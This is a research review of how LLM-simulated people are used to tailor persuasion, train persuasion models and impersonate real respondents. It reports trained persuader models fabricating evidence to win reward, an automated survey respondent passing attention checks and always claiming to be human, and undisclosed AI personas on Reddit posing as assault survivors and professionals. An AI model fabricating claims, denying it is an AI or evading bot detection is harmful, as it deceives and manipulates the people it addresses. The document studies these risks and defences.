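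The experiment measured what personal information adds to a conversation in which even the untailored models could adapt, because people reveal a lot about themselves as they talk. It is therefore not a full test of tailoring. On the other hand, the models received each person's actual opinion and reasons, which is more than a simulation of the person's group could supply, so not knowing what people thought can't explain the small gain. The models may still not have known what would change people's minds.

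Hackenburg and colleagues take the result as support for theories in which people respond to messages in similar ways. By the formula above, the result is also consistent with responses that vary more but that the model predicts poorly. If a model in effect chooses among ten arguments, a gain of 0.43 points could mean that individual responses vary by only 0.3 points and the model predicts them perfectly, or that they vary by 1.4 points and the model predicts them with a correlation of 0.2. A better simulator could multiply the gain only in the second case, because in the first the predictions are already perfect.

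### Tailored messages without a conversation

A model that writes a single message cannot learn about the reader as it goes. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, the team that introduced silicon sampling, compared such messages with conversations in two American experiments in May 2024, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on schools (1,819 people). GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view. Some people read a general message, and others read one based on their own traits and beliefs. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation, in which GPT-4 either argued directly or asked questions to draw out the person's own reasons for changing position.

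Most treatments shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message was not clearly better than the general one. The experiments could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed a gain as small as the British one. The two studies' results on tailoring are therefore compatible. Their results differ more on conversation, which the British study found to be 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

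Argyle and colleagues also compared the general and tailored messages that GPT-4 had written. The messages differed in presentation, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments overlapped strongly, so the comparison was not skewed by one set having better arguments. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of giving different groups different arguments, which is what a campaign would want a simulated audience for.

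*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, by Hackenburg and Margetts, had also found no advantage for GPT-4's tailored political messages, however many traits the model used. They suggested that the strongest argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it, or that GPT-4 may represent the beliefs of narrow demographic groups inaccurately and so tailor its messages badly. The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against reading the result as proof that tailoring fails. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed and said that their finding might be a lower limit on what models can do.

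### When the model misjudges the group

The second explanation links tailoring to fidelity. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) came closest to examining it. In this study, GPT-4 wrote messages in the language and beliefs of Democrats or Republicans without naming the party, and 4,955 Americans read them. Messages that imitated the reader's own party differed in persuasiveness from GPT-4's ordinary messages by about 1.2 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Readers could tell which party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time.

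The team suggests that GPT-4 may have misrepresented the parties' beliefs, or reduced each party to its most common view and so sounded like a stereotype. Earlier studies found both faults in simulated survey answers. The low recognition rate fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a message can reflect a party's values without making its origin obvious. The experiment also didn't compare more and less accurate imitations.

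Imitating the style of the party opposing the reader's sometimes made a message less persuasive. Messages against vaccine mandates were 3.7 points more persuasive in the style of the reader's own party than in the other party's style, but no more persuasive than in GPT-4's ordinary style, so the whole difference came from the other party's style making them less persuasive.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar loss with appeals for donations. Appeals tailored to a group the reader didn't belong to consistently did worse than general ones. Correctly tailored appeals raised more money than general ones in only one of two experiments. In that experiment, American participants had written appeals for their own demographic group, while the writers in the other had to address several groups. The paper suggests that the closer match between writers and readers explains the difference.

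How accurately a model simulates a group might affect how well tailored messages work. Models asked to speak for some groups have produced answers closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own words, so messages based on those answers might have the same weakness. But the two donation experiments also differed in other ways, and neither varied how well the writers understood the group.

### The debate study and its correction

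The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They assigned each of 900 people a side on a topic such as school uniforms, then had them debate GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

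With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with its side by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked them. This figure reflects both the use of a model instead of a human and the added personal information. The effect of tailoring alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them, which the original article reported as statistically significant (P = 0.04).

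The original estimate came from a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues put the increase in odds at 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6% and a P value of 0.07. If 50% of people facing the untailored model ended above a given level of agreement, an estimated 60% of those facing the tailored one would do so, with an interval from 49% to 69%. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit or none. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage for personalization.

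The article's language analysis also gives little sign that GPT-4 used the facts much. GPT-4's writing had very similar features with or without them, although the team found individual debates in which it used them effectively.

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) misleadingly describes the 81% figure as the gain from giving models their opponents' demographics. In its own experiment, a plain version of GPT-4o-mini changed people's minds in the intended direction 43% of the time, and a tailored version 34%. With only 33 participants, that difference could easily be due to chance. The tailored version used much of its space to empathize and restate the other person's view, which left less room for facts. If information is what persuades people, this kind of tailoring can make messages less persuasive.

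### Personality and advertising

Matz and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), before most of these political experiments. They matched ChatGPT's messages to psychological traits such as personality and moral values, rather than to age or race. In seven sub-studies covering marketing, politics and health, matched messages influenced people's attitudes and stated intentions. This was some of the first evidence that a model could automate tailoring.

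Psychological traits might be more useful for tailoring than demographics, because a demographic group contains many kinds of people. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) argues that tailoring needs this richer information to be effective. But in the British experiment, models had people's own reasons for their views and the gain was still small, so richer information is not enough by itself.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested ads written for people high in openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants chose the language model's tailored ads 51.1% of the time and human-written ones 48.9%, effectively a tie. In a second study with 800 people, the model's ads used general appeals, such as to authority, and participants chose them 59.1% of the time. These results don't establish that general appeals work better than tailored ones, because neither study compared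 the two directly and the second used images as well as text.

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), ran real ads for a newspaper article on Meta's platforms in Britain. Three language models wrote candidate ads for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55, and the team used the best. Some ads imitated the group's supposed way of speaking, some added themes associated with the group, and some emphasized parts of the article suited to it. None of these approaches significantly increased engagement (likes, shares, comments and similar reactions) compared with a general ad. Among people over 55 who saw the ads, imitating older people's supposed way of speaking reduced engagement from 19% for the general ad to 14%.

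Only about 500 to 800 people saw each version, so the margin of error for a comparison within one group was roughly five points. A modest gain could have gone unnoticed. Meta's system also chose which users in each group saw an ad, so this was not a true randomized experiment.

When the team set no target audience, the style of an ad affected who saw it. An ad written in a style meant for women reduced the share of men among its viewers from 63% to 54%, but one written in a style meant for older people actually lowered the share of over-55s, from 14% to 8%. A persuader might therefore use tailored wording to influence who receives a message, even if the wording doesn't make the message more convincing.

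The team also asked 800 people which ads they preferred. Men, women and young adults favoured the general ad, although it had done no better on the platform. Older adults thought their peers would like the ad that had reduced engagement. An ad test on simulated people that reproduced these survey answers perfectly would therefore still have recommended the wrong ad for older adults.

In a field experiment in India, Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, worked with a shop that sells eco-friendly products and sent its customers ads on WhatsApp. The trial covered more than 21,000 people, according to MIT IDE's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025). Videos in which an AI-generated presenter spoke a customized script increased engagement by 6 percentage points over a general video and by 9 points over a personalized image.

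A personalized image did worse than a general video, so the format mattered. Comparing the personalized video with the general video is a better test of tailoring, but it doesn't show that knowing a customer's group helped. People may click because a video seems to address them individually, and making such a video doesn't require understanding what people in their group believe. Getting someone to click is also much easier than changing their mind about immigration.

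### Why the results disagree

The table gives the result of tailoring in six of the studies that had an untailored comparison.

| Study | Setting | What the message was fitted to | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political conversation | Opinion, reasons, demographics | +0.43 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | Political message | Traits and beliefs | No clear gain |
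| Salvi and colleagues | Debate | Six personal facts | Odds +49%, not significant |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Donation appeal | Demographic group | Gain in one experiment of two |
| El Fraihi and colleagues | Live social media ad | Age or gender | No general gain, one loss |
| Kapoor and Kumar | Live video ad | Individual customer | About +6 points in engagement |

Differences in the comparison condition are the biggest reason these studies appear to disagree. A model's tailored message can beat a human opponent because the model argues better, whether or not the tailoring helps. *Personalized to Persuade* describes a similar case in work by Lin and colleagues. Personalization looked like the most effective strategy after three experiments. A fourth added a control group that received no personalized answers, and *Personalized to Persuade* counts personalization as ineffective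 in that experiment.

Sample size matters nearly as much. If people's changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 12 points, a study needs about 560 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain, and about 12,000 for a 0.43-point gain. With 150 people per condition, roughly what Salvi and colleagues had for each version of GPT-4, a difference must be at least 2.7 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain is 0.43 points, any significant gain found in a study of that size will be at least six times too large.

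Format, topic and type of trait may also matter, but the studies differ in several of these at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. The psychological studies measured attitudes and intentions in several fields, the large political ones measured opinions, and the field experiments measured clicks and reactions. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) raises the possibility that tailoring a reply to the conversation it joins helps where tailoring it to a demographic group does not.

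Pooling many studies in a meta-analysis would normally help to separate these influences, but Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found only seven that met their criteria for *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, with 12 effects and 17,422 participants. On average, the difference in persuasiveness between models and humans was practically zero. Results varied widely, but neither the model, the format nor the topic explained a significant part of the variation on its own.

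Together, the three factors appeared to explain 82% of the variation in results. But the combined statistical model estimates six numbers from 12 results, and some of its estimates look unstable. The disadvantage of a single message compared with a conversation grew from 0.05 to 0.49 standard deviations once the other factors were included, and GPT-3 models appeared more persuasive than GPT-4 models. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the combined model may fit chance patterns. Only one of their seven studies used personalization, and it was the debate study that its authors later corrected, so the meta-analysis can't show whether tailoring works.

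### Tailoring with an accurate simulator

No published experiment appears to have tested messages tailored by a simulator whose accuracy for the target group was already known. In most of these studies, a model received a few facts about a person and wrote a message to suit someone like that. Nobody first checked whether the model could predict which arguments would persuade that group more than others. A null result might therefore come from a poor simulation of the group, and it doesn't show what a good one could do.

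Tappin and colleagues tested messages on people, then used machine learning to choose the most persuasive ones for particular demographic groups. Timm and colleagues report that this was 70% more effective than sending everyone the single best message. If so, knowing how groups actually respond can help considerably. But Argyle and colleagues list the same study among those with muted and conditional results, so the advantage probably depends on the issue.

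Some studies cover parts of the missing experiment. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), digital twins predict how a particular participant will rate a health message, using that person's details and up to seven earlier ratings. Such ratings don't measure whether a message changes the participant's attitude, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) found that a persuading model got similar scores when it debated people and when it debated simulations built from their profiles. However, a judge model gave those scores, and similar averages don't show that the simulations can identify the best argument for each person.

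A direct test of whether a simulator's fidelity matters would first measure the effects of many messages on real members of several groups. Researchers could then rate simulators by how well they predict the differences between groups, and use a good one and a poor one to choose messages for new participants. Other participants would receive the best general message, a message chosen from the human results, or one meant for a different group. If fidelity matters, messages chosen with the good simulator should work better than the general message and those chosen with the poor simulator, and almost as well as those chosen from the human results.

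Such a test would probably need thousands of people in each condition, and even a clear gain might shrink outside a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a single open conversation about universal basic income moved opinions by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, ten times the effect of eight weeks in which an assistant worked such arguments into people's chats without telling them. Creating a simulated population is cheap by comparison, at under 50 cents per task according to *MetaPersona* (2026), which acknowledges that someone could use realistic synthetic audiences to optimize persuasive messages.

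## Persuasion models trained on simulated audiences

A persuader can use simulated people to choose among finished messages or to train the model that writes them. In training, the model writes several messages for the same purpose, simulated listeners react, and the training adjusts the model to write more like the messages that got the best reactions. If the reward, the number that training tries to increase, depends only on the listeners' reactions, a false claim gets as high a reward as an equally convincing true one.

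Simulated listeners make it practical to train persuasion models, because training can take thousands of reactions, which would be slow and expensive to collect from people. But training also makes errors in the simulation more serious. When a faulty simulator ranks ten leaflets, the worst it can do is pick the least effective of the ten. Training keeps changing the messages, and it rewards the model for producing whatever the simulator overrates.

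### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, and were told to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 personas, each with a short first-person biography. Each persona read two versions of a message, wrote down its thoughts, and chose one of the versions. This audience did not represent any real population. The two biographies printed in the paper describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

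One training method used only the versions that most of the audience preferred. The other also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. The table shows results for the second method. A faulty message is one that misrepresents the product or, in the other two settings, contains figures that are not in the source.

| Setting and model | Audience choices won against the untrained model | Faulty messages before training | Faulty messages after training |
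|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Training made every model more popular with the audience, and faults increased in five of the six rows. The share of campaign speeches with populist language also rose, from 23% to 25% for Llama and from 27% to 30% for Qwen. Many of the false claims were small. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

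The paper's abstract gives the increases in relative terms, which makes them sound larger. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation means about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts contained invented figures, up from 17. That increase is too large to be chance. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from about 23 to 27 of Llama's pitches, could easily be chance. The abstract also pairs that 14.0% with a 6.3% gain in sales from the other training method, and its election figures combine results from two different models.

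In sales, competitive success may have had little connection to the loss of alignment, though El and Zou describe the pattern as a trade-off between success and alignment. Only 2.6% of the trained Llama model's pitches misrepresented the product, so false claims can explain little of its 5.9-point gain. A seller could probably have removed those claims and kept most of the gain.

The choice of audience also affected what the models learned. El and Zou repeated the training with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. Popularity rose by about as much as before, or more. Misrepresentation in sales again increased, by 18% on average, as did populist language, by 19%, but invented figures in campaign speeches did not. Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour fell by 6%, after increasing by 22% with the first audience. El and Zou suggest that populism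 and exaggeration appeal to most audiences, while other tactics may depend on details found only in the biographies.

### Fabricated evidence and how to reduce it

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in a setting where false claims are easier to identify. They used records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror, who could not see the list and gave a probability of conviction after each of three arguments. Evidence the prosecutor cited counted as fabricated if it was not on the list.

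The reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's probability. With jurors who started at 10%, the untrained prosecutors, Qwen3 4B and 8B, raised it to 59% and 47% on average. After training, both raised it to 96%. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six, although the prompt included an instruction to be honest. The trained models also fabricated more on two tasks they had not trained on, pitching a house to a buyer and giving nutrition advice.

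An analysis of 8,800 simulated trials helps explain this. Inventing evidence, misrepresenting evidence, and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final probability. Logical argument was also associated with a higher probability, but the reward did not favor it over lying. Some fabrications may have been errors rather than deliberate deception, because training also made the models worse at recognizing their own fabricated claims.

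Listing the permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced the use of forbidden ones at first, as did fine-tuning the model on honest arguments beforehand, but both effects faded as the model trained for persuasion. A penalty for each forbidden tactic worked better. Combined with the list in the prompt, the penalty reduced the use of such tactics by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. Adding honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini increased the reductions to 72% and 60.5%.

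Training on all three measures made the models less persuasive than training on belief change alone. The average shift in the juror's belief grew by 31% for the smaller model and 48.5% for the larger, compared with about 76% and 132%. The penalty also reduced coercive tactics more than distortions of fact. Models trained to spot fabrications did so almost perfectly, but they used forbidden tactics about as often as before. A company that wants honest persuasion therefore has to reward honesty directly, and it may have to accept a less persuasive model.

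A single model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and also decided which tactics to penalize. A prosecutor could therefore learn to exploit that model's weaknesses, both as a listener and as a judge of honesty. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that simulated jurors may not respond as people would, and they did not establish whether larger models behave the same way.

### Do the gains carry over to people?

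The large British experiments found that further training can make a model more persuasive to people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found a gain from training on persuasive arguments but no further gain from a later stage of training on preferences. Neither result shows that practice on simulated people alone is enough to make a model more persuasive to real people.

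El and Zou provide the most direct evidence that training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to real people. They showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before this training and one after. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the same share as the simulated audience. El and Zou's calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats the 925 choices as independent, though they came from only 38 people and 49 products. The test also covers only one model in one setting, and nobody had to spend money. They point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabricated claims, which might discourage a model from making them.

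Most other studies have tested trained persuaders on other models. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, created the set of Old Bailey trials that Wei and colleagues later used. They varied how simulated listeners respond to evidence. A perfectly rational listener follows Bayes' rule, which gives the correct probability after each new piece of evidence. A more conservative listener moves only part of the way:

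new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × belief under Bayes' rule,

where χ is between 0 and 1. If the old belief is 10%, Bayes' rule gives 60%, and χ is 0.5, the new belief is 35%. Small models that trained on several kinds of listener changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models that trained only on rational ones, even when the new listener was GPT-5-mini. This suggests that flattening also makes a simulated audience less useful for training, because listeners who all react alike give the persuader less to learn from.

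*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also reports that a trained persuader worked on listener models that were not used in its training. Such results show that the persuader does not rely on the quirks of a single model, but it could still rely on quirks that many models share. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains conversational models on simulated users, acknowledges that simulators from different developers may share biases and that nobody has tested its results on people.

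### Tricks that work only on simulations

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example of such a shared weakness. Its system, PersuasionTrace, asks people or simulated listeners how much they agree with a claim after every message in a conversation. One persuader in the study only repeated that the claim was true or false, without giving arguments. Ordinary simulated listeners changed their beliefs more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In an example about internet censorship, a listener's belief stayed at about 3% after GPT-5's arguments but rose to 92% after repetition alone.

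The team then ranked this persuader against five leading models. It came second with an ordinary simulated listener and first with one whose prompt also described how related beliefs were connected. It came last with a third kind of listener, whose beliefs were stored in a Bayesian network (a set of linked probabilities) that a program updated according to the strength of each argument. A company that trained a persuader on either of the first two kinds of listener might get a model that mostly repeats itself.

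The third listener's resistance to repetition does not prove that it resembles people, because the team assumed that people would resist bare repetition and did not test this on human participants. A judge model scored the third listener's conversations 81 out of 100 for humanlikeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for those of the ordinary simulated listener. But the two simulated listeners had almost the same average error (0.143 and 0.145) when the team compared their belief changes with those of real people who had started from similar positions. Moore and colleagues treat this comparison as a pilot because the differences were small and they had few human results.

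The invented figures below show how much three approaches change people's beliefs, in points, and how much change two simulators predict. In this example, listeners can't check the evidence.

| Approach | Effect on people | Poor simulator | Good simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| True evidence | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Invented evidence | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Bare repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 |

A model trained with the poor simulator would learn to repeat itself, which has no effect on people, while one trained with the good simulator would learn to invent evidence, which does persuade them. Greater fidelity makes the training transfer to real people, but it does not make the persuader more honest. *MIMESIS* likewise warns that a higher reward does not guarantee that users benefit, particularly when the persuader's goal conflicts with their interests.

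A poor simulator can also hide how well a persuasion model works. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for persuading residents to leave before a wildfire. It learned from recorded evacuation conversations when to switch between strategies, such as reassuring a resident or giving firm instructions. The team compared it with a model that had no examples and with one that looked up passages from past conversations.

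| Residents | Strategy-switching system | Model without examples | Model with past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 63% | 81% | 78% |
| Played by people | 79% | 74% | 68% |
| Simulated, revised version | 92% | 88% | 78% |

Of the three systems, the strategy-switching one persuaded the fewest simulated residents but the largest number of human ones. The team then revised the simulation to give residents firmer needs. For example, a driver stranded with elderly passengers would leave only if the system offered a definite transport plan. After this change, the three systems ranked in the same order with simulated residents as with human ones.

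This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each system had only 54 conversations with people. The strategy-switching system succeeded in 44, and the model without examples succeeded in 42. The team also improved the strategy-switching system's prompts while revising the simulation, so either change could explain the new ranking. The people were playing characters and faced no real fire.

### Knowing the listener's profile

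Simulated listeners may also exaggerate the value of tailoring. In *Ψ-Bench*, giving ten models the listener's full profile raised their persuasion scores by 18% on average. A mismatched profile, tested with two of the models, brought little or no benefit. In the British experiments with real people, tailoring added only about 5% to the persuasive effect. The measures differ, but there is also reason to expect a larger gain in simulation. A profile contains almost everything that distinguishes one simulated listener from another, whereas a real person's profile leaves out most of what might change that person's mind.

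The comparison with people in *Ψ-Bench* involved only five participants and 50 conversations. Persuasion scores for people and for their simulations had a correlation of 0.45. But the persuader was the same model throughout, so the correlation reflects which people and topics made persuasion easier. It does not show that a model that improves at persuading simulations also improves at persuading people.

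### Testing persuaders without exposing people

Researchers can also use this setup defensively, to test how a persuasive system behaves before it interacts with real people. This can work even with crude simulated listeners, because researchers can check for lies without relying on the listener's reactions. Wei and colleagues identified fabrications by comparing the prosecutor's claims with the evidence list.

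The choice of listeners can still affect how much a persuader lies. The smaller of Wei and colleagues' models used false information in 73% of trials after training on jurors who started out undecided, and in nearly all trials after training on jurors who strongly presumed innocence. A safety test with one agreeable audience could therefore miss much of the lying.

Estimating how much harm a manipulator would do requires a more realistic simulation. *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi et al., 2024) describes one in which simulated residents of an invented town use a private social network during a mayoral election. With 20 residents, adding one who spread disinformation seemed to erode the leading candidate's advantage quickly. With 100 residents, it made little difference. The team ran each version only once, and the leader also lost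 ground in the run without a manipulator, so these results show what the tool can do more than what would happen in a real town.

Puelma Touzel and colleagues argue that such tools help correct an imbalance, since manipulators can already experiment on the public while researchers cannot ethically do so. They also caution that simulations need support from real-world evidence. In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) compared simulated political personas with human data for a similar purpose and found that the personas varied too little within groups and expressed stereotyped ideological views. A defence that protects this simulated population could still fail people whose views do not fit the stereotype.

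## Simulated people passed off as real ones

In the studies so far, persuaders used simulated people to plan or practise messages for a real audience. A model can also answer a survey or join an online argument in character while everyone else assumes it is a person. This second kind of manipulation deceives people about who is speaking, and it doesn't require an accurate prediction of what will persuade them.

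### An automated survey respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested a program that takes online surveys by itself. Westwood gave the program a new persona for each run, drawing traits such as age, race, party and income at random using census estimates. OpenAI's o4-mini then answered as that person.

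Survey firms use attention checks to catch bots and careless respondents. The program took 20 of these checks 300 times each and failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. When asked outright whether it was a human or a language model, it always answered that it was human.

Westwood then added a short instruction to favour one party. Without it, 38% of the simulated respondents preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. That share rose to 97% when the instruction favoured Republicans and fell to 1% when it favoured Democrats. The respondents' stated party hardly changed, so a pollster who checked only the mix of parties would not have noticed the manipulation.

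Few such answers are needed to change who leads a close race. If a poll of n real people gives a candidate a lead of d (as a share of respondents), and k fake respondents all back the opponent, the lead becomes

(dn − k) / (n + k).

If a poll has n real respondents and one candidate leads by a fraction d of them, adding k fake respondents who all back the opponent puts the opponent ahead once k exceeds dn. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 fake ones could have changed who led. By the formula, those numbers correspond to leads of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 points. Overturning a 10-point lead would take about 160 fakes, so the numbers are small largely because the race was close. Westwood also calculated that 55 to 97 fakes could have put the opponent ahead by more than the margin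 of error.

Fake respondents can distort a poll's results for a subgroup more easily than its overall results. Suppose a national poll includes 100 real members of a group, split evenly between two candidates. Adding ten fake members who all choose the same candidate would give that candidate a 9-point lead in the group but barely change the national result.

All this assumes that the fakes get into the poll. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey's checks is much easier than lasting on a survey panel, where the company records each account's behaviour and looks for coordinated activity. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the program's code, which prevents others from verifying the results, though releasing it would have given fraudsters the tool. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and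 the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their objection about panels is still a good one, because Westwood had not tested the program on a working panel. Westwood also accepts that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be selected for the poll, and that polls that recruit by random phone number or address are probably immune.

### How many respondents are fake

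In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI respondents on seven platforms. They first gave their tests to 211 people in person to find out how often humans fail them. They then counted the respondents on each platform who failed at least one of the five best tests.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
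|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch's MTurk sample | 41.0% |

These rates may be too high in one respect, because a person who pastes in text or looks up an answer can also fail. The samples were also small, at 76 to 205 people per platform, and Prolific's rate was not significantly different from that of the people tested in person. A preprint by researchers at Prolific, summarised in *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), gives lower figures. It attributes fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses on 12 platforms to chatbots, but about 16% on Amazon's MTurk. Both studies find large differences between platforms.

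The tests caught every respondent that ran on an improved version of Westwood's prompt without human help. They also caught six programs that outside experts had built without seeing the survey. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests in advance, passed all four that it attempted. It cost $6.23 per survey, and a participant earned only $1, so Zhang and colleagues consider it useless for making money. But someone who wants to change the leader in a national poll could easily afford it, since 52 completed surveys would cost about $320. That person would still need the accounts and advance knowledge of the tests.

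Most fake respondents may still be human. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes the researcher Litman, who found that apparent bots are often people in other countries who speak little English and want the payment. Pew Research Center illustrates the incentive with someone who runs five AI accounts and completes 200 surveys a day at $1 each. If each account completed that many, the person would earn $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, which recruits at random and sends each member fewer than two surveys a month, the same fraud would earn about $22.

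Pew measured false answers in an opt-in poll, which people can sign up for themselves. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), 18% of 11,114 respondents made at least one claim that was almost certainly false. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station. AI probably produced only 1% of the written answers, but the poll was conducted in November 2024, and the coders could recognise only an obvious AI style.

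Respondents who said they were Hispanic were 22 percentage points more likely to fail these trap questions than those who said they were white. Mercer attributes this to insincere respondents who claim to be Hispanic, in many cases probably falsely. Pollsters look hard for Hispanic and young respondents, so the claim may help someone qualify for more surveys. Some bogus respondents also answer yes to every question, including one about Hispanic origin. In an earlier Pew study, errors for Hispanic and young adults were nearly twice as large as for the whole population. Fake respondents therefore most distort the results for the same groups that simulations are supposed to help pollsters reach.

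Removing the fakes made the election figures less accurate. The unscreened poll had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied, when Trump had won by about two points. Screening with trap questions gave Harris a 3-point lead, and an automated screening service gave her a 6-point lead. The real respondents included too many Harris supporters, and the bogus ones had partly hidden this by saying they had voted for Trump. The bogus respondents with the worst answers favoured him by about 30 points. In the earlier study, bogus respondents had favoured Joe Biden, so they may name whoever won.

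Checking respondents' names and addresses against voter records made the sample worse. The share who said yes to nearly everything rose from 7% to 12%, because many honest respondents had refused to give their details and many bogus ones had given details that matched.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Simulated people have been used to deceive members of the public as well as pollsters. Researchers at the University of Zurich put AI personas into conversations with users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, who did not know they were in an experiment. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds an argument convincing awards its writer a mark called a delta.

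Over about four months, the team's accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some comments used arguments tailored to the poster's age, gender and politics, which a model had inferred from their Reddit history. These comments succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 17% for general ones and a human baseline of about 3%.

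These results come from a preliminary draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Dividing 137 deltas by 1,783 comments gives a success rate of under 8%, so the higher rates in the draft must use a different denominator. The human baseline comes from people who chose to comment, which makes it a weaker comparison than people assigned at random to the same discussions. A delta also shows only that someone publicly reported a changed view that day, and the change may not last. However, the one-point difference between tailored and general arguments is consistent with the small effects of tailoring in larger experiments.

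Many of the accounts claimed identities that gave their arguments extra authority. One posed as a male survivor of sexual assault, another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and others as a trauma counsellor, doctors and lawyers. The team compared three versions, but none isolated the effect of these claims, so the experiment can't show whether pretending to belong to a group made the arguments more persuasive.

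The users reportedly did not notice anything, but Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. An account's behavior can expose a simulated persona even when its posts convince everyone who reads them.

The team did not ask the users for consent and told the moderators only after collecting the data. It also falsely told the model that the users had consented. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reprints the team's defence that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The researchers had also read each comment before it was posted to check that it was harmless.

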